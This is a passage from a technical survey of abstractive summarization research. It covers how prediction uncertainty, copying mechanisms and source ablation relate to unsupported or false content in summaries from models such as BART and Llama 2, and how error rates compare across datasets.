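Xu and colleagues then looked at attention to see how the source might produce these patterns. At each decoding step, they added up each source token's attention weights across all heads in all decoder layers. Some tokens, such as full stops, attract attention at almost every step and so carry little information about any particular choice. The researchers therefore discarded the 5% of source tokens that most often received heavy attention.

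They computed the entropy of the remaining attention weights. When the entropy of the next-word prediction was below 0.5, the attention was also concentrated on a few source tokens. Attention entropy rose with prediction entropy until the latter reached about 1.5, then stopped rising, except in BART trained on CNN/DailyMail.

Xu and colleagues next measured how much attention each source word received by adding up the weights at every position where it occurs, much as the pointer-generator does for P_copy. At low-entropy steps, the attention centred on the word the model had just written and the word it was about to write.

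This suggests a simple copying routine. After writing "felony", the model finds "felony" in the article and copies the next word, "counts". Xu and colleagues present this only as a possible mechanism, and they doubt that concentrated attention itself causes low prediction entropy. The routine closely resembles what induction heads do in LLMs.

There is experimental evidence that copying circuits called induction heads make LLMs more certain, at least when they answer questions from a text. In *INTRYGUE*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) disabled the five strongest induction heads by replacing each head's output with its average. They did this for correct answers during which these heads had been especially active. Disabling them raised entropy and lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disabling five random heads did.

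Xu and colleagues did not check any of the summaries for errors, so their results relate wording to certainty but do not show whether uncertain wording is more often wrong. The experiment also does not show whether the matching wording came from the source. Two of the three researchers later tested this by withholding the source.

### Does uncertainty go with unsupported content?

The most direct early evidence comes from tasks other than summarization. In *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, Xiao and Wang (2021) studied systems that caption images or turn tables into sentences. They split entropy into two parts, one from tokens that would suit the input and one from tokens that would be false. Only the second part is a warning sign, but computing entropy does not separate the two.

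A hypothetical model that divides its probability equally among four accurate paraphrases has an entropy of 1.39 and no risk of error. One that gives 0.99 to a false word and 0.01 to a correct one has an entropy of 0.06 but is almost sure to be wrong. Xiao and Wang note that higher entropy need not mean a higher chance of error, and treat the relationship as an empirical question.

They labelled about 400 captions from each of four captioning models by whether the verb suited the picture. Among verbs with an entropy of 0.8 or less, 0% to 3% were unsuitable, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 44% of verbs with an entropy above 4. One model wrote "cake" with an entropy of 0.09 for a picture of a couple cutting their wedding cake, and 5.29 for a picture in which candles in the background looked like cakes.

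For the tables, they ranked the generated sentences by average entropy and had people judge the top, middle and bottom 5%. The table supported 99.0% of the most certain (lowest-entropy) sentences, 78.9% of those in the middle and 41.3% of the least certain. Fluency fell almost as much, from 100% to 46%, so high entropy in this test was a sign of poor sentences in general, not only of unsupported content.

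Xiao and Wang used this to change beam search. The ordinary version keeps the candidates with the highest log probability, and theirs first subtracts a penalty proportional to each candidate's uncertainty. They also trained several copies of each model to separate two sources of uncertainty. In one, every copy spreads its probability over many words, and in the other, each copy concentrates its probability but on different words from the other copies. This disagreement between copies was more closely related to false content than the spread was in all four captioning models, and penalizing it gave a better trade-off between false content and standard quality scores. Its correlation with false content was only between 0.27 and 0.36.

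### The first unsupported word

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) used 500 XSum reference summaries in which annotators working for Maynez and colleagues had marked unsupported passages. They fed these summaries word by word to BART and to a Transformer without pretraining, both trained on XSum, and recorded each model's entropy at every token.

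| Average entropy | One model | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Supported tokens | 2.39 | 3.69 |
| First token of an unsupported passage | 3.11 | 4.20 |
| Later tokens of an unsupported passage | 2.45 | 3.74 |

(The text and the appendix of the paper disagree about which column belongs to BART, and about one of the averages. The first unsupported token has the highest entropy in either version.)

Entropy rises where an unsupported passage begins and then returns almost to the level of supported text. A plausible reason is that the first unsupported word makes the following words easier to predict. Once a summary has "Nigel" where the article has "Zac", for example, the surname "Goldsmith" is easy to predict. Marking only high-entropy words would therefore catch the beginning of an unsupported passage and miss the rest.

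Journalists wrote the 500 summaries, so the entropies show that a model is uncertain where a journalist departs from the article, but they do not directly show that it is uncertain where it makes its own errors.

Van der Poel and colleagues propose that an uncertain model falls back on words that were frequent in its training data, whatever the article contains. Their remedy is to penalize such words, but only when the entropy is high. The usual score for a candidate token is its log probability given the article and the summary so far. When the entropy reaches a threshold τ, the new score is

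score = ln P(token given article and summary so far) − λ × ln P(token given summary so far)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that does not see the article, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the article and the token, which measures how much the article raises the token's probability.

Suppose the article is about a crash in Monmouthshire. In this example, again with invented figures, the summarizer gives "Manchester" a probability of 0.30 and "Monmouthshire" 0.25, and the language model gives them 0.20 and 0.01. Ordinary decoding picks "Manchester". With λ at 0.5, "Manchester" scores −1.20 + 0.80 = −0.40 and "Monmouthshire" scores −1.39 + 2.30 = 0.91, so the word that depends on the article is chosen.

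Using the penalty at every step lowered ROUGE by 3.13%, while using it only at uncertain steps lowered it by less than 1%. The measured gains in faithfulness were small. One automatic score rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the plain Transformer and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART, but a second fell for both models. Van der Poel and colleagues put more trust in the first score because it was trained on XSum and the second on CNN/DailyMail. They had no human judgments of the new summaries.

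One of the paper's examples also shows that the penalty can leave serious factual errors. The source article reports that an Audi driver hit and killed a man on a motorbike. With the penalty, the plain Transformer wrote that the driver "crashed into a car which killed a couple".

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) refined the idea in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* by comparing a token's probability with its probability in texts on the same topic. They reasoned that an article about a court case, for example, makes common phrases from court reporting more likely, whether or not they fit the case. On XSum, the method improved faithfulness and relevance to the source.

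### Tests on the output of LLMs

For LLMs, researchers can measure entropy on the models' own errors. They usually use RAGTruth, a collection of LLM responses in which annotators marked unsupported text. It includes summaries, answers based on supplied passages, and texts generated from structured data. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen item without an error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

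Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed the entropies for responses by Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. Entropy identified the first token of an unsupported passage with an AUROC close to 0.8, though detection varied greatly between responses. For later tokens, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5. The median passage was six to eight tokens long, so entropy could barely detect most of the unsupported text. This agrees with the result on the journalists' summaries, and here the errors were the models' own.

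An obvious way to check whether a summary contains any unsupported content is to average the entropy over the whole text, but a single uncertain token has little effect on the average of a long text. Average entropy detects unsupported content poorly in LLM summaries, for which Kuleshova and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.64 on CNN/DailyMail articles and 0.57 to 0.69 on XSum, depending on the model. It works fairly well for short answers to questions about a passage, where the AUROCs were mostly between 0.75 and 0.83.

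Kuleshova and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to copying. Induction heads lower entropy, but when they are active, certain neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, tend to be active too. These neurons flatten the distribution and raise entropy again. When the researchers disabled the induction heads, the entropy neurons became less active, and when they disabled the entropy neurons, entropy fell. An accurate, copied passage can therefore have misleadingly high entropy.

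They corrected for this by multiplying entropy by a number that is small when the induction heads are active. The better of their two versions reached 0.60 to 0.69 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.62 to 0.73 on XSum. It beat average entropy for most models but was still far from reliable.

A broader comparison gives little reason to expect other uncertainty scores to do much better. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* tests 46 of them on four sets of tasks, and their results were closest to chance on RAGTruth. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the best predictor was response length, with an AUROC of 0.75. Annotators found unsupported content in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth. Within any one fifth, length barely predicted which responses had unsupported content.

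Scores based on mutual information, including the version that van der Poel and colleagues introduced for decoding, were often among the worst in that comparison. This does not directly contradict their results, since a penalty can steer a model towards better words even if it grades finished text poorly. But it is a reason for caution about the idea behind the penalty. Most of the LLMs in these tests are small open models, because the scores need probabilities or internal states that commercial systems may not provide.

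The choice of quality measure also affects which uncertainty score looks best. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 uncertainty scores against 31 measures of summary quality, using summaries by BART, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The measures did not always agree closely with human judgments, and the paper recommends evaluating uncertainty scores against several unrelated measures. A score that predicts low ROUGE does not necessarily predict errors, because an accurate paraphrase can also differ from the reference.

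### Confident errors

Uncertainty cannot reveal an error that the model makes with confidence. Such errors are common in question answering, where researchers can first check whether a model knows an answer. *HACK* (2025) found that when LLMs answered wrongly despite having the relevant knowledge, they were highly certain in 9% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, the prompt and the certainty measure. In one setting of a related study, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of Mistral's errors were above the threshold for high certainty. Many correct answers in *HACK* had low certainty, so a strict threshold would also flag many correct answers.

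According to *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), whether a model shows uncertainty when it makes an error depends on the cause. Missing knowledge, too much randomness in decoding and failure to follow the input usually leave signs of uncertainty, but a false belief learned in training does not, because the model has no competing answer. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly finds that errors from wrong knowledge can be confident and consistent across repeated answers, and recommends comparing the output with outside evidence.

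The percentages from question answering do not carry over to summaries, where the model is given the relevant text. But the two situations overlap when a summary adds something the source does not mention, such as a first name or the year of an election. If the model has learned the wrong year and writes it with a probability of 0.99, the low entropy does not reveal the error. Comparing the summary with the article would still show that the article does not mention that year.

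## Does wording that matches the source come from the source?

When a word pair appears in both the summary and the article, the model may have taken it from the article or learned it in training, and the match alone doesn't show which. New wording can likewise restate the article or come from somewhere else. Researchers separate these cases by reading the model's internal values, or by changing its input and checking whether the prediction changes.

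### A switch that can be read

The pointer-generator is the easiest model to examine because p_gen gives the weight of the vocabulary distribution at every step. Wilber and colleagues compared a network trained on CNN/DailyMail with one trained on XSum and found that mean p_gen over the test articles was 0.204 for the first and 0.828 for the second. The CNN/DailyMail network mostly copies, while the XSum network uses its vocabulary by default and copies little besides names and quotations. In a summary about a rollercoaster accident, for example, p_gen fell at "Smiler", the name of the ride.

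In both networks, the switch also tended to give more weight to whichever distribution was more certain. p_gen was negatively correlated with the entropy of the vocabulary distribution (−0.47 and −0.55) and positively correlated with the entropy of the copy distribution (0.12 and 0.54).

These readings often disagree with labels based on matching word sequences. For example, about half of the five-token sequences that end in sentence-final punctuation generated by the CNN/DailyMail network occur in the article, compared with 12% in the reference summaries. When p_gen was high, the network often produced the token that came next in the passage it was already copying. When Wilber and colleagues forced the network to use its vocabulary more, it mostly swapped single words and introduced errors.

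Copied words can also form a phrase that doesn't appear in the source. If the network copies "died" from one sentence and "on" from another, the pair "died on" counts as novel.

So p_gen shows which of two distributions a word came from, but not whether the word depends on the article. The network also uses the article, through attention, to compute the vocabulary distribution, so it can rely heavily on the source even when the weight on copying is low.

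### Withholding the article

BART has no switch to read. Xu and Durrett (2021), in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*, therefore tested whether it would have predicted the same word without the article. They first let the fine-tuned summarizer write a summary as usual. At each token, they then gave the summary so far to other versions of the model and compared the predictions:

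- BART before fine-tuning on summaries, with no article.
- The fine-tuned summarizer, with no article.
- The fine-tuned summarizer, with only part of the article.

To measure how far two predictions differ, they add up the differences in probability over the whole vocabulary:

D(P, Q) = |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …

The distance between two predictions is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no token in common. In one CNN/DailyMail summary, the text so far was "Danny Welbeck was named man of the". The full summarizer and untuned BART without the article both gave "match" a probability of 0.99, so the distance between them is at most about 0.02. The summarizer without the article gave "year" a probability of 0.99, so its distance from the full summarizer is almost 2.

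Each token thus has two distances, and Xu and Durrett plot them as a point on a map. They chose the boundaries of the regions by inspection, and report that the exact values matter little because many points lie in the corners or along the edges. For XSum, the map looks like this:

| What the prediction matches | Distance from untuned BART, no article | Distance from summarizer, no article | Share of tokens |
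|---|---|---|---|
| Neither: the model needs the article | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 69.6% |
| Both: general language knowledge is enough | up to 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 17.6% |
| Only untuned BART: learned in pretraining | up to 0.5 | 1.5 or more | 2.5% |
| Only the summarizer: learned in fine-tuning | 1.5 or more | up to 0.5 | 2.1% |

About 8% of tokens fall between these regions. Prepositions and determiners make up half of the tokens that need only language knowledge. The rest include predictable completions such as "Nations" after "United".

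About three-quarters of the word pairs in XSum summaries do not appear in the article, yet more than two thirds of the summaries' tokens depend on it. Much of the new wording therefore draws on the source, although comparing word pairs can't show this.

One summary of an article on the London mayoral campaign contains several kinds of token. It reports that David Cameron has urged people to vote for the Conservatives in the mayoral election, and refers to "Labour's Sadiq Khan".

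| Next word | Probability from untuned BART, no article | Probability from the summarizer, with the article |
|---|---|---|
| for (after "vote") | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Khan (after "Sadiq") | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| mayoral | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Cameron (after "David") | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A word-matching program would count "Khan" as copied because it occurs in the article, but the model can supply the name without the article. It needs the article to produce "Cameron", whom the article refers to as "the prime minister". When Xu and Durrett showed the summarizer just the word "minister" with a little surrounding text, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. The summarizer combined the source with knowledge of who held the office.

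The test can miss dependence on the source because every version of the model receives the summary so far. "Khan" is easy to predict only after "Sadiq", and "Sadiq" did depend on the article, since masking "Khan" in the article cut the probability of "Sadiq" from 0.97 to 0.38. A token in the language-knowledge region can therefore depend on the source indirectly, through the words before it.

Xu and Durrett caution that if a version without the article makes the same prediction, the article was not necessary for it, but the full model may still have used the article. Removing the article also gives the summarizer input unlike anything in its training. As a check, they fine-tuned another copy of BART to write summaries from empty input, and its top prediction matched that of the summarizer without the article in 55% of cases. They consider this high, since there is no reason to expect two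 models without the article to agree where the article is needed.

### Phrases remembered from training

The two small regions contain words that the model could have memorized. Some of the clearest cases of words coming from pretraining are in CNN/DailyMail. One summary begins "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", and the article gives the surname as "Jenner". Without seeing the article, untuned BART gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, while the summarizer gave 0.99 to "Min", presumably the start of "Minogue". Several famous people are named Kylie, so such high confidence may come from memorization. "Man of the match" is weaker evidence of memorization, because it is a set phrase in football reporting.

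Xu and Durrett suspected that BART had seen some of the test material during pretraining. They searched OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, for reference summaries and counted a page as a match if it shared more than three seven-word sequences with a summary. They found matches for 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test examples (4.46%) and 442 of the 13,368 validation examples (3.31%). More than 90% of the matches contained large parts of the reference summary. They searched only pages from CNN's and the Daily Mail's own sites over a few months, so the true overlap is probably larger. But they could not verify exactly which pages BART was trained on, and fine-tuning might also have made the model forget ordinary facts about which names go together.

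Fine-tuning on XSum teaches the model the BBC's house style, including its set phrases and how it writes sums of money. For example, 0.5% of XSum's summaries begin with "In our series of letters from African journalists", which introduces a BBC column. In XSum's training summaries, "from" follows "letters" 49% of the time, compared with 2.6% in CNN/DailyMail. Across the whole fine-tuning region, the second word of a pair follows the first 16.2% of the time in XSum's training data and 6.0% in CNN/DailyMail's.

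### Which sentences a word depends on

To find where in the article a summary word came from, Xu and Durrett ran the summarizer on each sentence alone and recorded the highest probability it gave to that word. On CNN/DailyMail, this was at least 0.95 in three quarters of cases. On XSum, it was at least 0.69 in three quarters of cases and at least 0.96 in half. Most of the CNN/DailyMail summaries consist of long runs of words that depend on the article and that a single sentence can explain. This is much better evidence of copying than matching word pairs, and on CNN/DailyMail it supports the results of word-pair matching.

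The experiment is also relevant to the attention patterns that Xu and colleagues had interpreted as a copying routine. Xu and Durrett ranked the article's tokens by attention and by several other methods, including integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributes to a prediction. They then showed the model only the top-ranked tokens. For XSum words that depend on the article, the typical probability (converted here from the average loss) was about 1% with no article tokens and 40% with the whole article. It was 12% with the 16 tokens ranked highest by integrated gradients, 10% with the 16 ranked highest by attention, and 3% with 16 random tokens. Attention therefore helps identify relevant words, though integrated gradients is slightly better at it.

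The model sometimes needs more than one source sentence to predict a word. Xu and Durrett took the cases where no single sentence was enough for the model to give the word a probability of 0.5, and tried every pair of sentences. A pair raised the probability by at least 0.5 over the best single sentence in 16.7% of these cases on CNN/DailyMail and 6.0% on XSum. Most of these were choices of content at the start of a summary, and only some were sentence fusion in the usual sense, where one summary sentence combines facts from several source sentences.

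One XSum article reports that a mountain biker named Atherton completed an unbeaten World Cup season. The summary calls the competition the "UCI Mountain Bike World Cup", although "UCI", the abbreviation for cycling's governing body, was not in the article text the model received. The model gave "UCI" a probability of 0.09 or 0.16 when shown only one of the two most useful sentences, and 0.71 when shown both. One mentions the world champion and the World Cup, and the other lists riders from Australia and France. The model inferred an international event and added the name from what it had learned in training.

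In the other example, the article says that Charlotte Dujardin and her horse Valegro won Olympic gold in dressage, and that the Games in Brazil will be the horse's last. The summary instead says that Dujardin is retiring. Two source sentences together led the model to this false claim, so a summary can depend on its source without being faithful to it.

### Two routes for copying in LLMs

LLMs can also carry over meaning without the exact words, and researchers have found separate components for copying words and copying meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Besides the induction heads that copy one token at a time, they found concept-copying heads, which copy whole words or names. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which it stores as "window", "p" and "ane", a token-copying head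 attends to "window", the next token, while a concept-copying head attends to "ane", the last token of the word, where the model tends to gather the whole word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues identified the heads by transferring their outputs from one prompt to another, then disabled each group in turn. Without the concept heads, the models became worse at translating words and giving synonyms but could still copy nonsense strings. Without the token heads, they failed at nonsense strings but could still translate. They could copy ordinary English words with either group disabled. (The separation was less clear in Pythia, the oldest of the four models.)

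They also disabled 32 token-copying heads in Llama 2 and asked it to repeat a sentence from a novel. It paraphrased the sentence, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", moving a phrase and dropping "not without pleasure". Llama 3 rewrote a loop in a computer program as an equivalent one-line expression. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often paraphrase in ordinary summaries arises this way. But the interventions do show that a model can put content from its input into new words, and the bigram rule would count much of the result as generated.

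### Reading or remembering

The test of withholding the source also works for LLMs, which may hardly need the source when the text is famous. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the plots of 25 classic books. Each model wrote five summaries from memory, given only the title and author, and five from the full text, with an instruction not to use prior knowledge. Both models then judged which summary in each pair was more complete, giving each book a score from −25 (the full text always won) to 25 (memory always won).

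On average, summaries written from the full text beat those written from memory for every combination of writer and judge. The exceptions were a few books, including *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy*, where Gemini's summaries scored between 19 and 25 in favour of memory. Summaries from memory also did better for *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo* in several combinations. Some of Gemini's full-text summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were incomplete. The judges compared completeness without seeing the book, so the scores are weak evidence of accuracy. The experiment also can't show how much a model relies on memory when the book is in the prompt, but an accurate, detailed summary of a well-known book is poor evidence that the model read it.

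A more informative test changes the source so that it conflicts with what the model learned. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs sentences from Wikipedia and asked open questions about the topic. They split each answer into single facts and used another model to judge whether the supplied text implied each one. In English, it judged that the text implied about 70% to 75% of the facts in most models' answers, and about 55% for the reasoning models o3 and Qwen 3. The prompts asked the models to discuss a topic, so these figures can't serve as error rates for summaries. Tao and colleagues describe the measure as purely behavioural, since the remaining facts could be recalled or newly inferred.

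They then swapped the names of people and places in the text to make it false. The supported share fell for every model, by 2 to 11 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 76% to 65%. Most supported content therefore followed the text even when the text contradicted the facts. Some of the drop may be content that had matched the original text only because the model already knew it. Tao and colleagues instead suggest that models rely less on a text when it is false. Either way, a match between answer and source slightly overstates how much came from the source.

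### Looking for stored knowledge inside the model

Several recent methods use an LLM's internal values to try to measure how much it relies on the source. They are based on the approximation that, in a Transformer, attention heads move information from the prompt to the token being written, while feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, hold much of what the model learned in training.

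The best known is *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which gives each response two scores. For the context score, it averages the internal representations of the 10% of source tokens to which an attention head attends most, then measures how similar that average is to the representation of the token being written. For the knowledge score, it converts the model's state before and after a feed-forward layer into next-word probabilities and measures how much the layer changed them.

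Sun and colleagues applied the scores to Llama 2 responses from RAGTruth, the collection with human-marked errors. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher average context scores in responses without unsupported content. The later layers had higher knowledge scores in responses with unsupported content. They then disturbed the attention of heads that tend to copy, and separately amplified those later layers. Both changes lowered the probability of correct responses more than the same changes elsewhere did. This shows that the components matter for correct responses, but not that a given error came from memory. Their further analysis suggests that the heads usually attend to the right information, and that the main failure is the model losing it in later processing.

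The evidence is much weaker for summaries than these results suggest. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, reran the detector on each RAGTruth task separately. Its AUROC for three Llama models was between 0.73 and 0.82 across all tasks, but on summaries alone it was 0.58, 0.53 and 0.56, close to chance.

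The difference arises because the tasks have very different error rates. For the smallest Llama 2, annotators found unsupported content in 86% of texts generated from structured data but only 46% of summaries. A rule that flags every text generated from structured data, and nothing else, reaches an AUROC of 0.71 without using the response. The same imbalance may have affected the comparison of the 1,024 heads, because the heads could have been responding to the prompt's format.

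There is also evidence against the idea that errors come from too much stored knowledge. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) examined two Llama models as they wrote reports with numbered citations to supplied documents. They found that the feed-forward layers changed the model's state more at the digit of a correct citation than at the digit of a false one, and they suggest that stored knowledge can confirm what the model has read. In the smaller model, attention and the feed-forward layers pushed the state in similar directions when a citation was correct. In the larger one, the most accurate detector showed the opposite pattern.

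Dassen and colleagues criticize the earlier scores for counting attention to the instructions as attention to the source, and for relying on an imprecise translation into next-word probabilities. Their own measure has a similar weakness, because a large change in the model's state may reflect something other than remembered facts. They also studied citation digits, a special kind of token, so their result does not show what happens when a model adds a first name or a year to a summary.

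A third approach is to look for specific signals instead of assigning roles to whole layers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers selected the features that best predicted unsupported content and reached an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth for the smallest Llama 2, compared with 0.75 for Sun and colleagues' method. The activation of these features also changed when the researchers changed the facts in the supplied passages, so the features reflect the relation between source and output to some extent.

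That score again combines all three tasks. When Dubanowska and colleagues tested a simpler detector based on the same kind of features, it reached 0.62 on summaries, no better than a linear classifier on the model's internal state (0.64). These detectors also give one score to a whole response. RAGTruth marks the exact unsupported words, but Dubanowska and colleagues knew of no detector based only on internal activations that had been tested against those marks.

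## Are factual errors more common in newly worded text?

Models that reword a lot make more errors than models that mostly copy, but mainly when the models being compared were trained on different datasets. Among models trained on the same data, those that use more new wording are not reliably less accurate. Annotators who examined the text within individual sentences also found many errors in passages made almost entirely of the source's own words.

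### Comparing models

Durmus and colleagues, who counted how much each model copies, also collected human ratings of faithfulness. They first set aside every sentence that repeats an article sentence or an unbroken part of one, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful. From the rest they drew 1,000 sentences for each combination of model and dataset, and five people rated whether each sentence made sense. They kept a sentence if at least four said it did. (In a pilot, raters had disagreed about sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3".) Raters then compared 200 of these sentences with the article. The score is the average share of raters who judged a sentence faithful.

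| Training data | Model | Faithful | Word triples not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | Pointer-generator | 70% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FastRL | 68% | 50% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BottomUp | 64% | 42% |
| CNN/DailyMail | BERTSUM | 95% | 39% |
| XSum | Pointer-generator | 40% | 97% |
| XSum | TConvS2S | 39% | 99% |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 61% | 98% |

(TConvS2S is a convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues designed for XSum.)

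Models trained on CNN/DailyMail score 64% to 95% for faithfulness, and models trained on XSum score 39% to 61%. The pointer-generator scores 30 percentage points lower on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, and BERTSUM scores 34 points lower.

Within each dataset, the pattern does not hold. On CNN/DailyMail, BERTSUM writes three times as many new triples as the pointer-generator, yet raters found it far more faithful. On XSum, nearly all the triples from all three models are new, but the models' faithfulness differs by more than 20 points.

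The pointer-generator's 70% score covers only about 30% of its sentences on CNN/DailyMail, because Durmus and colleagues had set aside the rest as copies. If all the copied sentences are faithful, about 91% of its sentences are faithful overall, leaving out the few meaningless ones. The same calculation gives 96% for BERTSUM, 84% for FastRL and 73% for BottomUp. The pointer-generator's overall rate is therefore much higher than its rate on sentences it shortens or joins, because it copies so many whole sentences.

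Huang, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?*, found a similar order when they counted errors by type in ten systems' summaries of 150 CNN/DailyMail articles. The four extractive systems never misstated or invented a fact. Among the abstractive systems, a plain encoder-decoder network with neither pretraining nor a pointer did worst, with 304 misrepresentations of the source and 42 inventions. BottomUp misrepresented the source 68 times, and the pointer-generator with its add-on against repetition did so 16 times. BERTSUM and BART made the fewest such errors, 7 and 2, although they use more new wording than the pointer-generator.

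The extractive systems had other faults, unrelated to factual accuracy. Summaries made up of the first three sentences of each article contained 329 unnecessary passages and left out 196 key points, compared with 135 and 115 for BART.

### Unsupported words in XSum summaries

Maynez and colleagues collected more detailed judgments. For 500 XSum test articles, three trained annotators each read the journalist's summary and four models' summaries, marked every unsupported passage and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counts as having unsupported content only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

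| Summaries with | Intrinsic errors | Extrinsic content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 20% | 63% | 75% |
| TConvS2S | 18% | 72% | 79% |
| Transformer, no pretraining | 19% | 68% | 79% |
| BERTS2S | 17% | 64% | 73% |
| Journalists | 7% | 73% | 77% |

BERTS2S starts both its encoder and its decoder from the pretrained BERT. Its summaries were faithful to the article 27% of the time, compared with 21% to 25% for the other models. Maynez and colleagues then had annotators check the unfaithful summaries against the article, Wikipedia and web searches. The share of summaries that were either faithful or true was 35% for BERTS2S and 25% to 27% for the others, so pretraining helped, but most summaries still contained an error. More than 90% of the models' extrinsic content was false.

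The copy mechanism made little difference overall. The pointer-generator had the lowest share of extrinsic content and the highest share of intrinsic errors, though the four models did not differ significantly in intrinsic errors. The journalists' rate of intrinsic errors was significantly lower, at less than half the models' rate. The journalists' intrinsic errors can be harmless. For example, if an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" adds a correct fact that the article doesn't state.

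The journalists reworded more than any of the models and added unsupported content about as often. Maynez and colleagues presumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true. New wording accompanied false statements in the models' summaries but, if that presumption is right, mostly true background in the journalists'.

Error rates also depend on how annotators judge the summaries. The pointer-generator trained on XSum is 40% faithful in Durmus and colleagues' ratings and 25% faithful in this study. Durmus and colleagues removed meaningless sentences and asked one question about each remaining sentence, while annotators in this study searched each summary for unsupported words. Agreement is also lower on XSum. On average, 70% to 72% of raters in the earlier study gave the majority answer, and the minimum possible is 50%. Comparisons between models within one study are therefore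 more reliable than any single rate.

### Where two sentences meet

Error rates for whole summaries cannot show whether the errors are in the new wording. In CNN/DailyMail summaries, many errors occur where a model combines two article sentences. For *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*, Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers judge 500 fused sentences by five systems and 100 by the journalists. The workers found 62% of the systems' sentences faithful, compared with 88% of the journalists'. Two earlier studies had found errors in about a quarter of model outputs in general.

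Lebanoff and colleagues also recorded how each sentence combined its sources:

| How the two sentences were joined | Faithful | Content covered by the two highlighted article sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of similar length, end to end | 83% | 94% |
| A longer and a shorter part, end to end | 69% | 85% |
| A name or description replaced by one from the other sentence | 53% | 78% |
| Any other way | 25% | 27% |

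When a model joins two unbroken parts of an article end to end, only the join is new, but workers still judged 17% to 31% of these sentences unfaithful. The rate was higher for sentences that departed further from the article, which is some evidence, within one dataset, that more rewriting brings more errors.

The last row of the table exaggerates this trend. The workers saw two highlighted article sentences that a program had chosen by word overlap. For summary sentences in the last row, the highlighted pair usually didn't contain the relevant content, so workers may have judged the summary against the wrong passage. Lebanoff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the workers.

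Of BottomUp's fused sentences, 57% were faithful, 20 points below the rate for the pointer-generator, the model it is closely based on. Lebanoff and colleagues believe that BottomUp joins passages that don't belong together, as in the sentence about the world's oldest person. The comparison includes only 37 fused sentences from the pointer-generator, which rarely fuses sentences.

### What kind of phrase is wrong

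Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, sorted errors by the kind of phrase that contains them. They annotated 100 summaries by a BART model trained on XSum, and ten models' summaries of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles. On XSum, 60% of the errors were extrinsic. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries had an error, and most of these errors were intrinsic mistakes about events, caused by shortening or fusing sentences. In one summary, two boys from Delaware "are in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there.

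Comparing wording can help find an invented name or event, which usually brings new words with it, but it can miss errors like the one in the sentence about the boys, which attaches the right place to the wrong event. Durmus and colleagues saw the same division in their sample, where summaries from CNN/DailyMail models more often contradicted the article and those from XSum models more often added to it. One XSum summary reported that the basketball player Lamar Odom had been found dead in a helicopter crash, when the article said his condition was unknown.

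Goyal and Durrett's error detector applies the idea of overlap to grammar instead of word order. It checks each grammatical link between two words, such as the link between a verb and its object. Some training summaries are labelled only as a whole. When one is labelled as wrong, the training method assumes that every link also found in the article is correct and that at least one of the new links is wrong. In the sentence about the oldest person, this would point to the link between "died" and the date. This is a reasonable way to train a detector, but it does not test whether errors lie in new links.

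### Names that are not in the article

The most direct comparison of copied and new material concerns names and quantities. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, used BART to generate 77 summaries of each CNN/DailyMail article and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. From these they chose 50 summaries that contained both a name found in the article and one with no exact match there. Three annotators checked 145 names of each kind. Some of the names without an exact match were variants of ones in the article, such as a date in another format.

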